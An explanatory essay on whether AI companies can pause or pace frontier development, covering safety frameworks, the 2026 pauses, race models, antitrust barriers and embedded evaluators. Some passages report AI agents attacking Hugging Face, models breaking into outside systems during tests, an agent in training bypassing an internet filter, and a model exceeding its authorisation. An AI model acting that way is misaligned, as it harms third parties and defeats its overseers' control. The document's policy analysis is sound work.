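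Anthropic now promises more disclosure instead of a firm rule for stopping. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the trust requests it. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than they did under the old policy, though they no longer have a firm rule to hold the company to.

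### What the other developers wrote down

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, assessed the plans of the twelve companies that had published one. They scored each plan from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who is responsible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

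Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by adopting practices that other companies already had.

No plan scored above 50% on whether the company would halt development if its safeguards fell short. Four plans scored 50%, each with an important gap.

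| Company | Commitment to stop, in the plans assessed in 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on releases, and safeguards could fall if a rival lacked them |
| OpenAI | Halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level | Nothing on withdrawing released models, and a clause that allows comparison with rivals' practices |
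| Meta | Stop if its safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Applies only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

OpenAI's clause and the old Anthropic one both rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other models already pose. This reasoning can be sound in a single case. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, blocking the same answer elsewhere prevents little harm. But when several companies reason this way, the first to lower its standards gives the others a reason to follow, and each can truthfully say it added little danger. Meta's wording has a similar effect, because a danger is no longer unique once a second company's model poses it.

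Google DeepMind scored no more than 25% for its commitment to halt. It listed safeguards it "may include" when a model becomes dangerous and said it would update them "if deemed necessary", so the company decides both the measures and the timing. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise its rules too.

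xAI's safety plan shows how little a draft can constrain a company. The draft set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the limits on tests of hacking ability. In August it published a final version of the plan without those limits. xAI had also committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

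These scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behave, so a reckless company with a detailed document could outscore a cautious one with a short document. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also set the standard itself and helped write the plan of G42, an Emirati company that came third. However, its researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The wording of the promises to stop is probably the most useful part of the study, because it shows how much freedom each company has kept.

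### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

An older set of commitments better shows whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight promises about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it reported its models' limitations. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

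The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. However, companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Most of the commitments also didn't require companies to publish what they had done. A score of 53% therefore means the public could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, and the true rate of compliance may be higher.

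Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would show restraint under pressure. The White House asked companies to test models, share information, label AI-generated content and fund research, but not to give up a lead. Many of these measures require fairly little sacrifice, and some help to sell a product. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody can tell from the public record which of them the companies would have taken anyway. If outsiders could verify only half of these promises, they should not expect to verify one that requires more sacrifice, such as a pause, without better access.

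### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies slowed or stopped parts of their work. OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, when it was meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Its rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, with Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's company on 12 August and an experimental model from DeepSeek on 21 August. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

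Anthropic's pause was narrower. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted hacking tests run with outside partners. It had also suspended for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The company kept releasing models, with Claude Fable 5.1 following on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

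On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that training run. Within days it announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, a term it defined broadly. AP linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

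OpenAI also dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September but restricted access at first.

Meta delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. He apparently thinks companies can make such decisions well enough individually.

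### Can companies slow down after all?

These cases show that an AI company can pause unilaterally despite competition. OpenAI stopped work twice in two months while rivals were releasing models, and it gave up a launch planned for October. Written promises also did not reliably predict what companies did. In February, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause. Its remaining promises concerned highly capable models and competitors' safeguards, so they did not obviously require the pause it made in the summer.

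But the companies usually claim only that they can't slow down *enough* on their own, and a short pause does little to contradict that. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, even a two-week pause that stopped all of OpenAI's progress would have set the company back only about half a point. The actual pause covered only part of the training, and OpenAI could have used the time to fix problems that would have delayed it anyway, or moved its researchers and computers to other projects.

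Most of these pauses also followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or a test that its model had failed. Customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits they set, and an attack on another company can lead to lawsuits and investigations, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. None of the 2026 pauses clearly concerned the harder case of a rare danger that falls mostly on people other than the customers.

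OpenAI's September pause is the hardest to dismiss as a brief interruption. It covered far more work than the August pause, and its end depended on safeguards rather than a date, similar to what Anthropic had promised in 2023. But OpenAI alone decided when that condition was met, so the pause's value as evidence depends on how strong those safeguards were.

A slower long-run pace would show up over several releases. If a pause set OpenAI back three months, its models should fall below their earlier trend and stay there. If they returned to the trend within a release or two, the pause would have rearranged work without reducing it. Comparing OpenAI with rivals that did not pause would help separate the pause's effect from that of a shortage of chips or ideas, which could slow every company at once.

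Records of how computing power was used would give an answer sooner, because they could show whether the machines stood idle during a pause, moved to safety research or kept training other models. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in its sample week in July could serve as a baseline. A much higher share a year later would suggest a lasting change in priorities, while a brief jump and then a return to 6% would suggest a temporary fix.

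A company's reasons for starting and ending a pause also matter. Pausing because of a forecast or a preset threshold, before anything had gone wrong, and staying paused after a rival took the lead would be strong evidence of restraint. If the company instead restarted soon after a rival's launch, with its promised safeguards unfinished, that would be evidence against restraint. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to see the conditions for restarting before the pause ended, and someone inside, such as an embedded evaluator with employee-level access, would need to check that the company had met them.

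## Can companies agree among themselves to slow down?

Companies that won't slow down alone may still agree to do it together. Whether such an agreement would last depends on how dangerous they think racing is, and on how soon each would notice if another cheated.

### When pacing pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh imagine two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The firms' AI models are safe up to a threshold of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Once either firm crosses the threshold, both run the same risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, even if the other has stayed below it.

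Suppose, with invented figures, that full speed adds one unit of capability a year. Each unit raises a firm's own profit at a rate *α* of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate *β* of 30%. The threshold rises by *g* = 0.5 units a year, so both firms can stay safe by moving at half speed. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster above the threshold, *λ*, does not depend on how far the leading firm has exceeded it.

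If both firms race, each gains 50% a year from its own progress and loses 30% to its rival's, so profits grow by 20%. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow half as fast, by 10%, but there is no risk of disaster. Racing therefore offers ten extra percentage points of growth, which makes it worthwhile to the firms only if the risk is below 10% a year. In general, pacing together is worth more than racing together when

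*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Adding up all future profits gives the same answer. If the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 25% a year, pacing together is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or about 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing together is worth 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*), which is 10 times current profit if the risk *λ* is 5% a year, but only 5 times if it is 15%.

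A firm that expects its rival to keep racing will slow down only if the danger is much greater. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead, so its own speed determines whether anyone crosses the threshold. If it slows to half speed, it gains half a unit less capability a year, which lowers its growth by 25 percentage points. If the rival slowed too, the firm would lose less business and recover 15 of those points. Since it expects the rival to keep racing, it will slow down only if the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 25% a year.

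| Yearly risk above the threshold | Which strategies can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10% to 25% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 25% | Pacing |

Between 10% and 25%, the firms are in an assurance game, so an agreement could help them by changing what they expect of each other.

If the risk of disaster is below 10% a year, the two firms have no reason to want an agreement, because both earn more by racing. The public might strongly disagree, since at 9% a year, ten years of racing bring a 59% chance of disaster. The firms would still prefer to race because they don't bear the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of that harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

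Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two dividing lines would fall from 10% to 4% and from 25% to 10%.

### Why the firms might still race

Even if pacing is worth more, the firms may have waited too long to start. Models above the threshold remain dangerous even when nobody is improving them, so firms that pause still run the risk until safety research catches up. With a risk of 15% a year and the other figures as before, two equally capable firms would pause together only if catching up took less than about 15 months. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing.

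The model also assumes at first that each firm can see how capable the other's AI systems are. In practice, developers build and use systems internally before releasing them. A company could promise to slow down, race in secret and reveal a much better system months later. Its rival would probably respond by racing too, but by then the cheater would have a lead that earned it extra profit as long as no disaster happened.

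The greater the danger, the longer firms can take to learn of each other's progress without their agreement breaking down. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two firms can keep pacing at a risk of 15% a year if each learns of the other's progress within about 28 months. At a risk of 11%, the limit is about five months. If they take longer, each gains by cheating, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above 25%, secrecy no longer matters in the model, because even a cheater would lose more from the danger than it gained from the lead.

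Real companies don't know where the threshold is or how much risk they run by crossing it, and they may disagree about both. A company that believes the risk is 5% and one that believes it is 20% would want different things from the same agreement. More than two companies are also competing, and some trail the leaders by only a few months.

The results fit the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues set out in 2019. A greater danger makes racing worse for everybody, while early detection reduces both what a cheater gains and what its victim loses. They suggest that companies could improve their chances of cooperating by correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight and rewarding adherence to higher standards. For example, companies may believe that the race has a finish line. Askell and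 colleagues consider the case for this speculative, and think companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, so very few can have come from xAI or the Chinese developers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The total later reached 1,386.

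According to Fortune (2026), the letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not commit anyone to slowing down, but some signatories went further. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming surge in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow down.

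A letter like this could help in an assurance game, because each company would learn from it that many influential people at its rivals also want restraint. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, though a company might find it harder to cheat if it needed the help of hundreds of employees who had publicly asked for restraint.

Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. He wants every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers.

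He then wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He accepts that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. A further step concerns agreements with authoritarian governments.

When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling more powerful ones. He now favours slowing down because he believes an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, this resolves the biggest uncertainty in Gan's model, which is whether time makes AI safer.

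Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Rivals would need more exact terms to tell whether a company had broken its promise. They could, for example, cap the computing power each company uses for capability research, or list the tests a model must pass before anyone trains a stronger one.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. The following week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development.

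The White House accord of 29 September included more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to terms on internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and these terms do not limit how fast a company can develop AI. In Gan's model, much of the danger remains if safety work increases without a limit on capability research.

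### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic began keeping its promise within about five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes assessments by four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

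The table shows important differences between the terms of METR's arrangement at Anthropic, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those of Apollo Research's arrangement at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
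| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack, and OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the restrictions on its work an essential part of the deal. The right is useful because readers will at least know what the evaluators could not check.

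Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who she argued help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

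In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator who writes as thezvi, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord sets a lower standard than the pledge, so OpenAI may be keeping one promise while retreating from a stronger one. If so, the accord could have lowered expectations, at least for a company that had already promised more.

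Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. CNA reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic gives METR the highest of its three levels of access, but SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators some reason to avoid displeasing them.

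The biggest gap for a pacing agreement is in what the evaluators examine. OpenAI's assessors will mostly study whether its models behave well and its safeguards work, but the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe need to know how fast their rivals' unreleased models are improving. Anthropic considers details of its computing power and training commercially sensitive, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests that firms could become less careful if they knew exactly how close their rivals were.

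An evaluator could get around this by reporting only whether a company has stayed within an agreed limit. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to do this for the two of them. The companies would first have to agree on a limit.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification can make them lawful. An agreement among several developers to stop developing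 and releasing models for a while would restrict output, at least formally.

Even under the rule of reason, it might not help companies to argue that their agreement made people safer. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

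Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But a company would have to risk years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm to find out, so its lawyers might well advise against it.

The legal risk depends on how companies design a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops work on it and alerts the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger together and resume once they have met agreed safety standards. There are four ways to organise this:

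- **Voluntary.** Each company decides for itself, under pressure from the public. This raises little legal concern because there is no agreement, but it also does little to reassure rivals.
- **By contract between companies.** They promise one another to pause under set conditions. Felstead considers this the most exposed to a *per se* ruling.
- **Through one auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests everyone's models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products.
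- **By law.** The government requires the tests and the pauses. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the competition problem disappears.

In an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, companies need clear promises, ways to check them and consequences for cheating. These would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed, so making a pause more trustworthy would make it easier to sue over.

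AI companies have been sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, though they had signed no contract. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company by 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, but the case shows why a chief executive might hesitate to endorse a rival's proposal.

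### What a waiver would change

An antitrust waiver would protect companies from liability for certain kinds of cooperation. Amodei has asked for a narrow one, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

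Some existing law helps companies take smaller steps. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing warnings about AI, but it does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that other protections, including a law on joint research, also only partly cover pacing agreements.

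In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. The exemption could help companies warn one another about a dangerous model, but it was proposed for sharing information, not for agreements to stop work.

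New guidelines from the two agencies would be easier to obtain than a new law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how policy could allow cooperation on safety without giving up the core principles of competition law. But guidelines only describe when federal officials are likely to sue, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still challenge a pacing agreement in court.

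Even a complete waiver would only permit companies to cooperate, not make them want to or punish them for cheating. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, it could help if companies already prefer to pace development jointly and lack only a way to arrange it. If they expected to earn more by racing, they would not use it.

### Is pacing a cartel?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also suggest how to organise safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is similarly suspicious. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for the biggest companies to protect themselves from new competitors.

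Companies would have reason to want a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. They spend heavily on computing power to keep up with one another, and an agreed pause would let them all spend less and sell their current models for longer. Customers would have to wait longer for better models.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out development costs. If there were no danger, its two firms would always earn more by racing, so they would never form a cartel to slow down. Real firms might also slow down to save money. If racing costs each firm a large part of its income, both could profit from slowing down when the danger is well below 10% a year, or even when there is none. A company's support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that it believes in the danger.

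The charge that a pause would protect the leading companies from competition fits less well. If only the leading developers slowed down, they would soon lose much of their advantage over smaller ones, because the best open models have been only about four months behind this year. A pause would protect the leaders only if its rules also held back their challengers, for example by requiring safety audits that small companies could not afford. But a pause that left challengers free to overtake would soon stop reducing the risk, so a lasting agreement would have to cover some of the companies that critics fear it would keep out.

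Several competition officials argue that companies don't need an exemption to make AI safer. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Lehane has also said OpenAI does not need a waiver for its current talks.

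They are probably right about joint testing and warnings. A company can also delay its own model without asking anyone. But these replies do not cover the case that worries Amodei, where each company would wait only if its rivals promised to wait too. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions, and a binding pause would require them to give that up. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety work or give it special protection.

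The design of an agreement can make abuse harder, even though nobody can settle the dispute by examining chief executives' motives. A cartel would want a pause whenever sales of existing models were going well. If only a failed safety test could start the pause, and passing a published standard ended it, the companies would have much less room to use it for profit. An independent auditor could run the tests, and the companies could publish the agreement and avoid discussing prices and customers. Felstead wants the law to allow some coordination, but only under narrow conditions to keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

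### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to control their own dangers, with very different results. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to accept the programme's principles and codes of practice. But they reported on their own progress, and there were no explicit penalties for companies that fell short.

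King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, made companies cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that chemical plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join. They found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

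Companies chose whether to join, so the study cannot prove that membership itself slowed anyone down. Responsible Care may also have raised standards among non-members, which would make its members look worse by comparison. Still, a company could evidently benefit from the programme's reputation while doing less than competitors outside it. The White House accord carries the same risk, because a company can sign it and then choose a lenient auditor or give a rigorous one very little access.

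Nuclear operators built a stronger system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors visit each plant regularly and grade it. Some are on loan from other operators, so they know what to look for. The grades are secret, but the heads of the companies see how their plants compare, and a bad grade can make insurance more expensive.

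But pressure from other companies was not always enough. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and new managers took over. This supports Askell and colleagues' suggestion that INPO works partly because a regulator with real power backs it.

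Chemical companies and nuclear operators both had reason to fear accidents at other companies in their own industry. But the nuclear operators also had inspectors who could identify which company was endangering the rest, and a regulator that could close its plant. AI developers have the same reason to worry, as Anthropic told its investors, and embedded evaluators are beginning to inspect them. But nobody in the industry can yet stop a developer that ignores the evaluators' findings.

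AI companies also face competition that nuclear operators mostly did not. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers and share safety lessons without helping a competitor. An AI developer that pauses can lose customers within months, and the engineers who inspect its models might learn the secrets that keep it ahead. INPO's methods might therefore work better for sharing warnings and checking safeguards than for persuading developers to give up a lead.

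## What can a national government do that companies cannot?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom, the owner had to obey. No AI company has that kind of power over another, and the case for government starts from this difference. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some precautions that would make everyone safer cost a developer ground to rivals that skip them.
2. Only a law can make an unwilling rival take these precautions.
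3. If every rival has to take them, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage.
4. A government can also count harm to people outside the industry, which developers may ignore even when they cooperate.

If all this is true, a government can secure precautions that companies would not take alone or together.

The first premise applies mainly to precautions against rare disasters that mostly hurt other people, because buyers already reward many other kinds.

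Even without a law, large customers can demand safety tests from an unwilling company, and insurers can charge reckless companies more. But a developer can look for other customers or leave an industry body, while it can escape a country's law only by giving up business there. A government therefore has little power over a foreign developer that does no business in the country, and it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

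Equal rules protect careful developers only if they cover every serious rival and officials enforce them. If a law delayed the leading companies by six months but exempted smaller ones, the makers of the best open models, who are about four months behind, could take the lead.

Governments are also better placed than companies to consider harm to people outside the company, since those people can vote. But officials also want economic growth and military strength, and they may accept more risk than the public would. How much a government achieves in practice therefore depends on the rules it chooses.

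### What each kind of rule changes

Disclosure laws make developers publish their safety plans and test results. In an assurance game, these laws can give each developer more confidence that its rivals are being careful, though they don't reduce the reward for racing. They can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, if the law punishes a company for ignoring its own plan. But the company still writes the plan, so it can avoid punishment by promising little.

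A government can require companies to report incidents, which helps officials and other developers learn from a failure before it happens again. This requirement gives a company more reason to prevent embarrassing incidents but less reason to look for them, because the company can't report what it never noticed.

Independent audits reduce that problem and make cheating harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, a smaller fine is enough to stop racing when inspectors catch more of the racers. Auditors also need a clear standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one.

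These three kinds of rules mainly affect how much effort a company puts into safety and how honest the company is about it. They slow development only by the time the extra work takes.

A power to block releases has more effect on the race, because a developer that finishes first with an unsafe model can't sell it before fixing the problem. Companies would then compete to pass the safety test first. The power affects how quickly companies release models, but a company could keep developing stronger ones while it waited. It would also come too late to prevent an accident during testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, unless it covered companies' internal use of models. If officials block a safe model, the public has to wait for its benefits.

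Legal liability makes a developer account for damage to outsiders, but only up to the amount it can pay. It should work best for harms of moderate size that a court can trace to one company. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The risk of such lawsuits might lead a developer to spend longer on testing, though the law would not specify how long.

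A government could slow the race directly by capping the compute that each company uses for capability research, or by forbidding anyone to train a stronger model before meeting certain conditions. Nobody could then get ahead by researching faster than the limit. This may make a large difference, since a safety quota in Gan's model achieves far more when combined with such a limit. But these limits also delay the benefits of AI for everyone, so a government that misjudges the danger could do a lot of damage with them.

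### When a race needs regulation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation helps, using a model of a race. Each team either follows safety rules or ignores them to work faster, and teams tend to copy whoever does best. A team that ignores the rules may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. When the race is short, the prize for winning matters far more than income along the way.

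Suppose ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast. The table shows each team's average payoff per round, on a scale where a safe team that won the whole prize would get 100. The payoffs leave out the small income teams earn before the end.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe team | Both safe | One unsafe, one safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 120 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one | 60 each |
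| 50% | 50 each | 75 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one | 37.5 each |
| 90% | 50 each | 15 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one | 7.5 each |

When the chance of disaster is 50%, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, so regulation can help. A penalty of more than 37.5 points every time a team neglects safety would make safety its better choice, whether or not its rival chooses safety.

At 20%, the teams earn more when both ignore safety, and a rule against it costs each of them 10 points. At 90%, safe teams do so much better together that others copy them, and regulation adds little. Han and colleagues find that regulation is needed when the chance of disaster lies between

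1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

where *s* is the speed of an unsafe team compared with a safe one. With *s* at 1.5, this is between 33% and 78%.

When the chance of disaster is between about 67% and the upper limit, a team does better by being safe if its rival is safe too, which makes the race an assurance game. At 70%, however, a team would choose safety only if it were at least 82% sure that its rival would too. Better information about rivals might therefore be enough to make companies choose safety in this range, but below it they need penalties.

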